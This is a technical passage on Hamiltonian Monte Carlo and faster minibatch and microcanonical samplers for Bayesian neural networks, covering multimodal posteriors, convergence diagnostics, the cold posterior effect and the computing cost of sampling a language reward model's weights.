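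A random walk has the same exponential slowdown. In *Does Hamiltonian Monte Carlo mix faster than a random walk on multimodal densities?*, Mangoubi, Pillai and Smith (2018) study two Gaussians at −1 and +1 with standard deviation σ, which is the example above with a = 1/σ. They tune HMC and the random walk to each explore a single mode well, and prove that both spectral gaps then shrink like e^(−1/(2σ²)), the same rate as in the energy calculation. HMC's advantage in high dimensions comes from using the gradient, which carries almost no information about the other mode.

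Longer trajectories don't solve the problem. Mangoubi and colleagues' bound implies that, in this symmetric example, a trajectory of duration T ends on the other side with probability at most T times the density at the midpoint. At a = 4 that density is 0.00013, so for a trajectory lasting a quarter of an oscillation, the probability is at most about 1 in 4,800. Doubling T doubles the bound, but it also doubles the number of leapfrog steps.

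A random walk can mix much faster with very large jumps. In the ±1 example, with a proposal standard deviation of 10, its mixing time grows only as a power of 1/σ. But choosing the jump size requires knowing roughly how far apart the modes are, and when there are many weights, such large jumps almost never land on plausible values.

These results assume that HMC simulates the motion exactly, with no leapfrog error. Mangoubi and colleagues expect similar bounds for NUTS but don't prove them. They also say HMC should outperform a random walk when one mode is long and thin, because the random walk may spend more time crossing that mode than moving between modes.

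### Which missed modes matter

Every copy contributes the same amount to the posterior mean of a reward. Wiese and colleagues prove that integrating over one copy and multiplying by the number of copies gives the full integral, apart from a negligible set of boundary cases, provided the prior is the same for every copy. A chain that explores one copy thoroughly therefore doesn't need to reach the others. In one of their experiments, a network had 2.6 × 10⁵⁴ equivalent weight settings, but its predictions had settled after 1,274 samples, each from a different chain.

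Missing a mode that computes a different function can seriously distort both the estimate and its uncertainty. Suppose the reward gap between A and B averages 2 in one mode, which holds 60% of the posterior, and −1 in the other, which holds 40%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each. The full posterior then has a mean gap of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and it gives A about a 64% chance of being preferred. A chain stuck in the larger mode gives a mean gap of 2, an 88% chance, and a standard deviation of 0.3, which is one-fifth of the correct value.

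R-hat can therefore differ between weights and rewards. If four chains each explore a different copy of the same mode, R-hat for w₁ is large because the chains never overlap in weight space. The chains match in function space, the space of rewards that the weights produce, so R-hat there is near 1. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, found R-hat near 1 for most predictions of image and text classifiers but very large values for some weights.

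In small networks, disagreement between chains about the weights can be harmless or harmful. In *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019) ran ten HMC chains on each of four classification tasks and kept 100,000 iterations per chain. On a penguin dataset, a 29-parameter network had an R-hat of 1.61 for its weights but classified every test case correctly. Accuracy is a weak check, though, because it depends only on which class has the highest predicted probability, not on how wide the uncertainty is.

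Their other example is a nine-parameter network trained on a noisy version of exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. R-hat was 13.9, even though the average effective sample size within a chain was above 25,000. Each chain moved freely within its own region but didn't reach the others. Average accuracy was only 75%, the score for getting three of the four input combinations right. When the team let ten random-walk chains exchange positions, accuracy rose to 88%. The network could therefore represent better functions, and permuted copies can't explain the failure.

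For a reward model, it makes sense to compute R-hat on reward gaps for held-out pairs. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, object that comparing chains this way penalizes them for finding different functional modes, which is the reason to run several chains. They instead split each chain into four parts and compare the parts, and they track each chain's predictive score as samples accumulate. These checks show whether each chain has settled locally, but not whether the pooled sample contains the modes in the right proportions. Disagreement between chains about a reward gap is a warning that the proportions may be wrong.

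### How separated the modes are in practice

The two-Gaussian example has a clear barrier, but in a real network, paths along which the loss stays low may connect the modes. Sommer and colleagues looked for separation between chains in each layer of networks with up to seven layers, fitted to small regression datasets. In the first layer, different chains occupied separate clusters. In the middle layers, the clusters spread out and merged, and in the last layer the weights became concentrated again. The team attributes this pattern to the inputs and outputs, which restrict the outer layers but leave units in the middle freer to change roles.

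This also makes an average R-hat over all weights misleading. Chains move more in the middle layers, which raises the within-chain variance and lowers R-hat there. The average can look acceptable even though the first-layer weights never mix.

Kobialka and colleagues report that posteriors look less fragmented as networks grow larger than the data require. They ran up to 10,000 chains and drew up to 10 million samples for a single network. In larger networks, the distribution of an individual weight, pooled over chains, was often smooth and close to the prior. Predictive scores levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains for a fully connected network and a convolutional one.

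The levelling off is encouraging because it suggests that a modest number of chains captures most of the variety in predictions that such chains can find. The smooth distributions are weaker evidence. Thousands of isolated clusters can look smooth in a plot of only one or two weights, so a plot without gaps doesn't show that any single chain could move between clusters. Kobialka and colleagues think one chain is unlikely to move between different assignments of roles to neurons.

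### Removing the copies

One remedy is to allow only one copy. In the two-unit example, requiring 0 < v₁ < v₂ rules out seven of the eight equivalent settings. Papamarkou and colleagues cite *Bayesian neural networks and dimensionality reduction* (2020) for evidence that such constraints improve mixing. That paper repeats the common complaint that samplers waste time exploring equivalent modes. For predictions, less time is wasted than this suggests, because samples from different copies are equally useful. One drawback of constraints is that the boundary can cut through a region of high probability where v₁ and v₂ are nearly equal.

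The alternative is to sample freely and relabel afterwards. Statisticians have long done this for mixture models, where the numbering of the components is arbitrary and chains can swap the numbers. This problem is called label switching. Chawla and colleagues encountered it when they used NUTS to fit a mixture of preference orderings. They matched components across draws with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one assignment. For tanh networks, Wiese and colleagues remove the sign flips and then cluster the hidden units to give each a consistent label.

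Relabelling makes the weights interpretable and shows how many functional modes the chains found. Neither relabelling nor a constraint can reveal a mode that no chain visited.

### Tempering

Tempering lowers the barriers themselves. It runs several chains at once, each on the posterior density raised to a power t between 0 and 1. At t = 1 this is the posterior, and smaller values flatten it. The barrier shrinks in proportion to t. In the example with a = 6, about 18% of trajectories have enough energy to cross at t = 0.1, compared with one in 33 million at t = 1. Chains at different powers occasionally propose to exchange positions, so a crossing made at a low t can reach the chain at t = 1. For chains at powers t and s, with heights U_t and U_s, the exchange succeeds with probability

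min(1, exp((t − s)(U_t − U_s))).

The number of chains needed grows with the number of weights. For a Gaussian posterior in d dimensions, the average height is d/(2t) above the floor. With a million weights, chains at t = 1 and t = 0.9 differ in height by about 56,000, so an exchange between them has a probability of about e^(−5,600). Neighbouring powers would have to be about 0.001 apart, and reaching t = 0.1 would take more than a thousand chains. Tempering only the likelihood reduces the number of chains, because directions that only the prior constrains then no longer affect the exchange probability.

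Papamarkou and colleagues used a tempering algorithm in their exclusive-or experiment but set t = 1 for all ten chains, which left the posterior unflattened. The experiment's higher accuracy therefore shows the benefit of sharing modes that different chains had already found, and doesn't show whether flattening the posterior helps.

### Many chains from trained networks

The most practical remedy is to train several networks from different random initializations and start a chain from each trained network. Starting chains at random weights instead can leave ReLU units inactive on all the data and so without a gradient from the likelihood. Sommer and colleagues found that such chains often got stuck almost at once. With fixed settings, HMC beat a linear regression in only 1% of their experiments, while NUTS did much better.

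Starting from trained networks fixed the stuck chains and cut the warm-up from 10,000 steps to 100. On a dataset of airfoil noise, the trained networks alone, which form a deep ensemble, gave held-out outcomes an average log probability density of 0.19. This rose to 0.50 with ten samples and 0.58 with 1,000. Gains on the other five datasets were mostly smaller, and on one of them short runs increased the average prediction error.

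The number of chains needed depends on how often a new chain finds the rarest mode. Wiese and colleagues consider three functional modes that a new chain visits with probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%. Their bound on the number of chains needed to find all three with 99% probability is 1,274. This bound is very loose, because the chance of missing the rarest mode after n chains is 0.92ⁿ, which falls below 1% at 56 chains. But the three probabilities are assumptions, and nobody knows them in advance for a real reward model.

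Finding every mode doesn't ensure that each gets its proper weight. With many short chains, a mode's weight depends on where the chains start, not on the mode's posterior probability. How often training finds a mode depends partly on the initialization and the optimizer, whereas its posterior probability depends on its height and volume. Sommer and colleagues weight every chain equally by merging all the samples, and Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) also weight chains equally in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, which uses a faster sampler.

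In the earlier example with reward gaps of 2 and −1, suppose nine of ten chains start in the first mode and none ever crosses. The pooled mean is then 1.7 instead of 0.8, and the standard deviation is 0.95 instead of 1.5. Running each chain longer doesn't change either number. Correcting them would require the posterior probability of each mode, which is an integral over a region of weight space, and sampling was meant to avoid computing such integrals.

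## What a sample costs on a whole neural network

Exploring even one mode of a modern network's posterior can take an enormous number of gradient evaluations. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues ran full-batch HMC, computing every gradient on all the training data, for image and text classifiers. They used 512 of Google's TPU accelerators because they wanted to study the exact posterior, whether or not the method was practical. Their study is the best available guide to how many leapfrog steps a deep network needs, although classifiers aren't reward models.

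### The 2021 experiment

The image classifier was ResNet-20, a convolutional network with about 270,000 weights, fitted to the small photographs of the CIFAR datasets. The text classifier was a CNN-LSTM, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers, and it classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. To suit HMC, the team replaced ResNet-20's batch normalization with filter response normalization and its ReLU units with Swish, a smooth alternative. Batch normalization makes the prediction for one image depend on the other images in its batch, so the likelihood no longer splits into one factor per image. Filter response normalization avoids this because it normalizes each image separately.

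They set the duration of each trajectory to πα/2, where α is the standard deviation of the prior. To see why, take a weight that the data don't constrain at all, so that its posterior is the Gaussian prior. The exact motion is then

θ(t) = θ(0) cos(t/α) + αp(0) sin(t/α).

At t = πα/2 the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so θ = αp(0). The new value depends only on the fresh momentum, which makes it independent of the old value.

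For ResNet-20, the prior variance was 1/5, so the prior standard deviation α is 0.447 and a trajectory lasts 0.702 time units. With a step size of 0.00001, each sample takes 70,248 leapfrog steps. The CNN-LSTM had a narrower prior, with variance 1/40, and needed 24,836 steps. For 270,000 weights, the d^(1/4) rule for identical coordinates gives only 23 steps, multiplied by an unknown constant. The posterior's unequal widths therefore probably account for most of the 70,248 steps.

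Each leapfrog step is a pass through the whole training set, or one epoch. One HMC sample for ResNet-20 takes about 70,000 steps, as many epochs as training 350 networks with a standard 200-epoch recipe. The three CIFAR-10 chains together used over 60 million epochs, or roughly 850 iterations. At about an hour per iteration on 512 TPUs, that is some 50 device-years. Izmailov and colleagues meant the samples as a reference for judging methods that need less compute, and state that they are not proposing HMC as a practical method.

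### How good the samples were

R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the CIFAR predictions and 98% of the IMDB predictions, though some individual weights were far from mixed. The predictions averaged over the samples were more accurate than those of a deep ensemble and gave the correct labels a higher likelihood. On CIFAR-10, HMC classified 89.6% of test images correctly, compared with 88.5% for the ensemble and 83.4% for a single network.

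The ranking changed on images corrupted with noise, blur and similar damage. HMC was less accurate than deep ensembles on these images, and under heavy corruption it was less accurate than a single ordinary network. This is probably because weights that clean images leave undetermined affect the predictions once the inputs change.

The evidence for convergence is weaker than it looks from the R-hat figures. A participant in the Stan forum thread *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?* objected that 1.1 is a loose threshold, well above the 1.01 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend, and that a noticeable share of predictions exceeded even 1.1. They also doubted that R-hat and effective sample size are reliable at all for networks of this size.

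Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, tested the released samples more directly by counting how often all three chains predicted the same class for an image. The chains agreed on 90% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images but on fewer than 60% under some corruptions. To see how much of the disagreement came from having finitely many samples, they built imitation chains by resampling the first chain with replacement. The imitation chains agreed on more than 94% of images in every dataset.

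Sharma and colleagues conclude that no single chain had explored the full range of predictions. Their comparison probably overstates the contrast somewhat, because resampling treats correlated draws as independent, which makes the imitation chains too alike. But the draws are correlated because each chain moves slowly, which is also a failure to explore. The result matters for reward models because optimizing against one tends to produce responses unlike the training pairs, and the chains disagreed most on inputs unlike their training data.

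### Does the exact posterior predict well?

A year before the HMC study, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had given a reason not to bother with exact sampling. They drew samples from

p_T(θ|D) ∝ exp(−U(θ)/T),

where a temperature T of 1 gives the true posterior. Tempering to help chains cross barriers uses T above 1, and Wenzel and colleagues did the opposite. A T below 1 gives a "cold posterior", which is as narrow as if the dataset contained every example 1/T times and the prior variance were T times as large.

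Cooling the posterior to temperatures below 1/10 greatly improved both accuracy and likelihood for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, while the true posterior did worse than a single network trained in the usual way. A CNN-LSTM on IMDB did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues asked what use more accurate approximations would be if the true posterior is poor.

Wenzel and colleagues first had to rule out a faulty sampler, because theirs used minibatches and skipped the accept-or-reject test. They compared it with HMC on networks of one to three layers with ten units per layer, using synthetic data for which T = 1 is optimal by construction. The two samplers agreed closely, and both did best at T = 1. On CIFAR-10, changing the batch size didn't remove the effect. They therefore suspected the prior. When they drew weights from it, a typical network assigned most CIFAR-10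 images to the same few classes. But no choice of prior variance removed the effect.

Izmailov and colleagues ran their chains for about 40,000 times as many epochs in total and found little sign of the effect. They traced it largely to data augmentation, since Wenzel and colleagues had used random flips and crops on CIFAR-10. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) reports that rerunning the earlier experiment without augmentation eliminated the effect.

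Data augmentation can cause the cold posterior effect by undercounting the data. Suppose training shows the network K altered copies of each image. The usual loss averages over the copies, so together they count as one observation. If they were independent, they should count as K observations, which is the effect of applying a temperature of 1/K to the likelihood. But the copies are strongly correlated, so the right count is between 1 and K. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) builds this correlation into the model and proves that tempering then approximates the correct posterior, matching it exactly in simplified settings.

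Data augmentation can't be the whole explanation. The IMDB model in the 2020 study used no augmentation and still did better when cooled. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, built augmentation into the likelihood in a principled way and still found the effect. Noci (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, showed that augmentation, bad priors and curated labels can each produce the effect alone, and expects no simple fix.

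Of these causes, curation is the most likely to affect preference data. Suppose three raters judge each pair independently, and the dataset keeps only the pairs on which all three agree, with one label for each. Three votes for A have probability σ(Δ)³, where Δ is the reward gap, but the ordinary loss counts σ(Δ) only once. Counting all three votes cubes the likelihood, which is the same as tempering it at T = 1/3. A full treatment would also model the discarded pairs. A developer who knows how the labels were collected can correct the likelihood directly and leave T at 1.

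### When the approximation is the cause

More recent work shows that an approximate sampler can produce the effect even when the model is right. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) studies a popular approximation that fits an independent Gaussian to each weight. It analyses linear regression with the correct prior and likelihood and no augmentation.

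Their simplest example has two inputs that are always equal in the data, so the data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. Suppose the exact posterior has a variance of 0.01 along the direction in which both weights rise together and 1 along the direction in which one rises and the other falls. The best pair of independent Gaussians has a variance of about 0.02 in every direction. That is far too small in the direction the data don't constrain, as textbooks warn, but twice the correct value in the one direction that affects predictions on similar data. Lowering the temperature to about 1/2 corrects the second error but makes the first one worse.

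Odgers and colleagues prove that this shortcut never underestimates the average predictive variance over the training inputs in such a model. They also find the reverse on unfamiliar inputs, where raising the temperature brings the predictions closer to the exact ones. The best temperature for held-out pairs from the training data may therefore be wrong for the unusual responses that a reward model later scores.

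Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven approximate methods on three image datasets, with four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. They didn't run HMC or use data augmentation. The independent-Gaussian methods improved markedly at lower temperatures, the Laplace approximation gave mixed results, and methods that train several networks while pushing them apart were much less sensitive to temperature. Changing the family of prior made little difference. They tuned each method for accuracy, which may have hidden some effects on the quality of the uncertainty.

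*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) says the effect is still not fully explained. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that it arises only when the Bayesian posterior underfits, which a bad prior, likelihood or approximation can cause. The strong 2020 claim that exact posteriors of deep networks generally predict badly looks wrong after the HMC results. A developer who finds that a reward model needs a temperature of 0.01 should look for an error in the likelihood, the prior or the sampler before accepting that value. For a roughly Gaussian posterior, cooling to 0.01 also shrinks every standard deviation tenfold, so predictions on held-out pairs could improve while error bars elsewhere become much too small.

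### Full-batch runs since 2021

Full-batch HMC runs on neural networks since the 2021 study all seem to have been much smaller. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification* (2024) reports two chains of 200,000 steps on an enlarged LeNet-5, a small convolutional design from the 1990s. The run took 170 hours on two Nvidia A100 GPUs and yielded 200 samples after thinning by a factor of 1,000. That total of 340 GPU-hours is less than the 512 TPU-hours the 2021 study used for a single CIFAR-10 sample.

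The radio astronomers used software by Cobb and Jalaian (2021), whose *Scaling Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks with Symmetric Splitting* presents HMC as feasible for large-scale machine learning. Their integrator splits the data into subsets and processes them in a symmetric order, so each update needs only one subset in memory while the trajectory still accounts for all the data. This lets HMC run on a single GPU. However, *Bayesian neural networks for predicting uncertainty in full-field material response* (2024) notes that Cobb and Jalaian tested relatively small models and used at most 100 leapfrog steps per trajectory. The 2024 paper applies HMC to convolutional networks it calls "modestly large" and describes most earlier uses as low-dimensional.

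Short trajectories use few leapfrog steps per iteration but can require very many per independent sample. With the step size and prior of the ResNet-20 run, a trajectory of 100 steps lasts 0.001 time units, and a weight that only the prior constrains keeps a correlation of cos(0.001/0.447), or 0.9999975, with its previous value. By the formula for effective sample size, one independent draw of that weight takes about 800,000 iterations, or 80 million leapfrog steps, compared with 70,248 for the full-length trajectory. Cobb and Jalaian's networks allowed other step sizes, so this figure doesn't describe their runs, but it shows why a small step count alone isn't evidence that HMC now needs little computation.

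Other researchers have moved away from full-batch HMC because it takes so much computation. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) says full-data gradients are often infeasible for large datasets and models, and uses minibatches instead. In *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks*, Millard, Murphy and colleagues (2026) introduced the data gradually to save computation, even on networks of 61,706 and 96,658 weights.

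### The same method on a language reward model

No one appears to have published an HMC run over all the weights of a language reward model. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the usual design, which replaces a pretrained language model's output layer with a projection to a single number. Training can adjust the language model's weights as well as the projection, so a full posterior covers billions of weights.

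The 2021 step count allows a rough estimate of the computation. What follows is an extrapolation from an image classifier to a model about 30,000 times as large. Take a reward model with 8 billion weights and 80,000 comparisons, with 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per pair. A forward and backward pass takes about 6 arithmetic operations per weight and token, 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. One full-data gradient then takes

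8×10⁹ × 80,000 × 1,000 × 6 ≈ 3.8×10¹⁸ operations.

One sample with 70,248 leapfrog steps takes about 2.7×10²³ operations. An accelerator that sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an Nvidia H100's peak rate, would take 21 years to draw it.

A single leapfrog step takes about 2.7 hours on the same accelerator, as long as ordinary training, which makes one pass through the data. Over a whole trajectory, the model processes 5.6 trillion tokens, which is more typical of pretraining a language model than of fitting a reward model.

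More hardware shortens the wait because separate devices can handle separate pairs, but the steps have to run in order because each starts where the previous one ended. With perfect scaling, 10,000 accelerators would finish a sample in about 19 hours. Even if every draw were independent, reaching an effective sample size of 400, the minimum Vehtari and colleagues recommend, would occupy those accelerators for about ten months.

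The samples are easier to store than to use. Each takes 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, so 400 take 6.4 TB. Scoring a response, however, requires a forward pass through every sample. For a prompt and response of 500 tokens, a pass takes about 0.02 seconds at the assumed rate. Scoring a million responses during training would take one accelerator 5.6 hours with a single reward model and 93 days with 400 samples. A developer could score with fewer samples, but the estimate of the spread would be noisier.

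### What could move the estimate

The number of leapfrog steps is by far the least certain input. It depends on the ratio of the prior's width to the step size, and nobody has measured the largest stable step for a reward model of this size. If the ideal d^(1/4) rule held between the two models, the step count would rise by a factor of 13.

A narrower prior could greatly reduce the number of steps. A reward model starts from pretrained weights, so a developer might centre the prior on those weights and give it a standard deviation of 0.01. The πα/2 rule then gives a trajectory of 1,571 steps, if the same step size still works. Narrowing the prior also changes the posterior, because it means assuming that the right reward model is close to the pretrained one. A diagonal mass matrix could also reduce the number of steps.

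The other inputs act in proportion. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Accelerator-years per sample |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| 273,000 pairs, as in the largest *RewardUQ* dataset | 73 |
| 13 times as many leapfrog steps | 280 |
| Prior standard deviation of 0.01 around the pretrained weights | 0.5 |
| 600 million weights instead of 8 billion | 1.6 |

All these figures leave out warm-up, rejected proposals and correlation between successive samples. They also leave out the extra forward computation that large models often need because their intermediate results don't fit in memory. Including that computation would add about a third.

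The need for higher numerical precision could add to the running time. The assumed speed is for 16-bit arithmetic, but a leapfrog step of 0.00001 changes a typical weight so little that 16-bit rounding would often erase the change. The positions and momenta therefore need at least 32 bits. The acceptance test needs even higher precision because it depends on energy differences of about 1. With 8 billion weights, the kinetic energy alone averages 4 billion, and 32-bit numbers of that size are 256 apart, so the program would have to add up the changes in energy at higher precision. If the gradients also needed 32-bit arithmetic to keep the energy error small, the whole run would take several times longer.

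Of the assumptions in this estimate, developers control the network's size most directly. A network with 270,000 weights, the size of ResNet-20, would need about 6 accelerator-hours per sample with the same data and step count. One accelerator would take about 15 weeks to produce 400 independent samples.

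## Faster relatives of HMC for neural networks

Several faster relatives of HMC compute each gradient on a minibatch, a small random part of the data, instead of the full dataset, as ordinary training does. They have sampled networks of about 11 million weights in one to three times the training time. To reach that speed, they drop the accept-or-reject test, so their samples come from a distribution that only approximates the posterior.

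### What minibatch noise does to the motion

For a random batch of b comparisons out of n, the estimated gradient is

∇Ũ(θ) = −(n/b) Σ σ(−Δ) ∇Δ + λθ,

where the sum runs over the batch. The estimate is right on average but very noisy. If the data determine the weights well, the full gradient at a typical sample is a sum of n terms that nearly cancel, and the noise is roughly √(n/b) times as large as what remains. For 62,000 comparisons and batches of 64, that is a factor of 31.

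The noise averages out in training as the learning rate falls, but in HMC it builds up as energy. Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, compare it to a random wind blowing on the puck. If the noise in one direction has variance V, a step of size ε adds noise with variance ε²V to the momentum, which raises the energy by ε²V/2 on average. They simulated a one-dimensional Gaussian with ε = 0.1 and V = 4, so each step adds 0.02. Over their 15,000 steps, this adds about 300 units of energy, whereas the total should average 1. A puck with that much energy swings about 24 standard deviations to either side of the mean.

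Periodically redrawing the momentum stops the runaway, but the samples still come from the wrong distribution. The accept-or-reject test would correct them, but one test on 62,000 pairs takes about as long as 320 minibatch steps. Testing every few steps would therefore use up the time that minibatches save, and with longer gaps between tests the energy drifts so far that the test rejects most proposals.

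### Small steps and friction

One remedy is to add so much other noise that the minibatch noise hardly matters. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, introduced this method, known as SGLD. It has no momentum, and its update is

θ ← θ − (h/2)∇Ũ(θ) + √h z,

where z is a fresh standard normal number for each weight. With a full gradient, this is HMC with a single leapfrog step of size √h and no accept test. In each step the minibatch contributes a variance of h²V/4 and the injected noise contributes h, so a small enough h makes the minibatch's share negligible. The error from taking finite steps vanishes too, which is why Welling and Teh leave out the test. Their convergence argument requires h to shrink towards zero during the run, and the chain then moves more and more slowly. They suggest that users could instead hold h constant once it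 is small, which leaves some bias.

Chen and colleagues kept the momentum and added friction. Their method, SGHMC, repeats two updates:

1. θ ← θ + εp
2. p ← p − ε∇Ũ(θ) − εCp + √(2ε(C − B̂)) z

Here C is the friction and B̂ is an estimate of B = εV/2, the strength of the minibatch noise. The friction removes energy as fast as the two sources of noise add it. If B̂ equals B, the posterior is the stationary distribution in the continuous-time limit.

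In practice B̂ is a rough estimate, and the simplest choice is zero. For a Gaussian posterior with constant noise, setting B̂ to zero is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 1 + B/C. In the toy example above, B is 0.2, so with friction C = 1 the temperature would be 1.2 and the standard deviation about 10% too large. In a network, V differs between directions, so some error bars would be inflated more than others.

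The momentum in SGHMC sometimes helps. On handwritten digits, SGHMC reached a low test error faster than SGLD. On a million film ratings, the two had nearly the same prediction error, 0.8411 and 0.8412, and both beat ordinary training, which had an error of about 0.854.

### How much computation subsampling saves

Welling and Teh estimated that once h is small enough for the injected noise to dominate, SGLD needs on the order of n/b steps to cross the posterior. That is a full pass through the data, which they acknowledge is a limitation. Their estimate assumes that the posterior is about equally wide in every direction. If it isn't, the number of steps grows with the ratio of the largest posterior variance to the smallest. For Neal's Gaussian with standard deviations from 0.01 to 1, SGLD would need on the order of 10,000 passes, whereas HMC needed trajectories of 150 leapfrog steps. Rescaling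 the weights to make the widths more equal reduces the number of steps for both methods.

Betancourt (2015), in *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling*, makes a stronger objection. A trajectory that uses one batch throughout follows the surface defined by that batch instead of the one defined by the full data, and smaller steps only make it follow the wrong surface more accurately. His simplest example estimates the mean of 500 numbers with a standard deviation of 2, which gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.09 for the mean. The mean of a batch of 10 is typically off by about 0.6, so the batch's surface is centred about seven posterior standard deviations from the right place. Even with a batch of 250, the centre is typically off by one posterior standard deviation.

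Drawing a new batch at every step lets some of these errors cancel. They cancel completely only if the trajectory uses every part of the data equally often. Cobb and Jalaian's integrator, for example, does this by sweeping through all the batches and back in reverse order, but that saves no computation. With fewer batches, the remaining bias grows with the number of weights unless the data become more redundant. Betancourt therefore has little hope for subsampling when data are sparse relative to the model. A reward model with 8 billion weights and 80,000 comparisons is an extreme case.

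The published version has a narrower title, *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Scalable Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Naive Data Subsampling* (2015), and later work tried less naive subsampling. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Energy Conserving Subsampling* (2017) uses the same batch for both the motion and the accept test, so the energy stays nearly constant and the test rarely rejects. A separate accept-or-reject step then decides whether to switch to another batch. In the journal version, Dang, Quiroz and Kohn (2019) report that this method compares favourably with SGLD and SGHMC. They also found that its performance depends on the quality of its control variates, which are quick-to-compute approximations to each data point's contribution that reduce the noise. Good control variates are much harder to construct for a deep network than for a regression.

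Johndrow (2020), in *No Free Lunch for Approximate MCMC*, argues from known convergence results that subsampling often can't improve performance much, which fits Welling and Teh's own estimate. Minibatch samplers are fast on neural networks mostly because they make far fewer passes over the data than exploring the posterior faithfully would require.

### Motion at a fixed energy

A different way to speed up HMC is to change the motion itself. In microcanonical Langevin dynamics, which Robnik and Seljak developed, the total energy never changes. They choose a form of the energy for which the positions visited at one fixed energy already follow the posterior, so the sampler has no need to jump between energy levels. The equations are

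dθ = u dt

du = (I − uuᵀ) [−∇U(θ)/(d − 1) dt + η dW],

where u is the direction of the momentum, a vector of length 1, and dW is random noise. The weights always move at the same speed. The factor I − uuᵀ removes any push along the current direction, so the gradient and the noise can only turn the path.

Dividing by d − 1 makes the path turn at the right rate. In a Gaussian with unit variances, typical draws lie about √d from the centre, where the gradient also has length of about √d. A path moving at right angles to the gradient then turns at a rate of about 1/√d. This is the curvature of a circle of radius √d, so the path stays at about the distance from the centre where most of the probability lies.

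The noise level η controls how quickly the path's direction is randomized. The stationary distribution is the posterior for any η, even zero, whereas HMC has to redraw its momentum to sample correctly.

Sommer and colleagues built this motion into Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles (MILE) in 2025 and left out the accept test. They argue that the test requires smaller steps as the number of weights grows, and that without it, a slightly smaller step makes the numerical error negligible compared with the error from having few samples. Because exact motion conserves energy, any change in energy over a step measures the numerical error. MILE adjusts the step size until the variance of that change, divided by the number of weights, meets a target. It lowers this target from 0.5 to 0.1 during warm-up. The target takes the place of HMC's acceptance rate, but it limits the bias without removing it.

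MILE starts each chain from a trained network. The chain takes 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps at two gradients per step, or 120,000 gradients in total, and keeps 1,000 or 100 of the samples. Sommer and colleagues compared MILE with a NUTS-based ensemble, which used about 1.1 million gradients per chain because NUTS nearly always reached its limit of 1,024 gradients per sample.

On all six regression datasets, MILE gave held-out outcomes a higher probability than the NUTS ensemble did. It took 5 minutes instead of 48 on bike-rental data and 20 instead of 153 on protein data, but was slightly slower on the smallest dataset. With the largest network, which had 106,190 weights and classified film reviews, MILE's accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 78.6% for the deep ensemble it started from. All of these runs used full-data gradients, so MILE alone doesn't solve the problem of large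 datasets.

### Letting the minibatch supply the noise

Microcanonical motion tolerates any amount of random turning, so minibatch noise might supply the turning without friction or injected noise. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* that this works if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Minibatch noise adds a small systematic push to the direction of motion, u. With equal noise, the pushes along the different axes add up to the rate of change of u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d², which is zero because u always has length 1. With unequal noise, the pushes don't cancel and the chain converges to a different distribution.

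They measured the damage by adding artificial noise to a ten-dimensional Gaussian with very unequal widths. The table converts their bias measure into the typical error in a coordinate's estimated variance. With full gradients, the microcanonical sampler's error was about 1%.

| Sampler | Equal noise | Unequal noise | Unequal, correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcanonical, no correction | 8% | 70% | 100% |
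| SGLD | 26% | 61% | 61% |
| SGHMC | 44% | 61% | 69% |
| Microcanonical, rescaled | 11% | 28% | 33% |

The last row shows their remedy, preconditioning. The sampler keeps a running estimate of the standard deviation of each weight's minibatch gradient and rescales the weights so that the noise is equally strong in all of them. Substantial errors remain. Standard deviations that are 15% too wide might be acceptable to a developer who uses them to penalize uncertain rewards, but this test has only ten dimensions.

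On small regression networks, the rescaled sampler did worse than MILE when both took the same number of steps. When both made the same number of passes through the data, it did nearly as well, with an average log probability for held-out outcomes of 0.63 against MILE's 0.67 on airfoil noise, and 2.02 against 2.20 on building energy use. In these tests, minibatches therefore brought no gain in quality at equal passes and required several times as many steps. Their advantage is that the sampler can stop after a few passes and can run on data that would not fit in memory.

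### A guardrail in place of the accept test

Rescaling wasn't enough for larger networks. On an image classifier with 428,000 weights, the chains diverged at every step size Sommer and colleagues tried. They added a check that tracks the size of recent energy errors, fits a Gamma distribution to them, and rejects any step whose error exceeds the 98th percentile. After a rejection, the chain returns to its previous position with zero momentum. The step size also shrinks by 2% after an unusually large error and grows by 2% after an unusually small one. They call the resulting sampler SMILE, or pSMILE with the rescaling.

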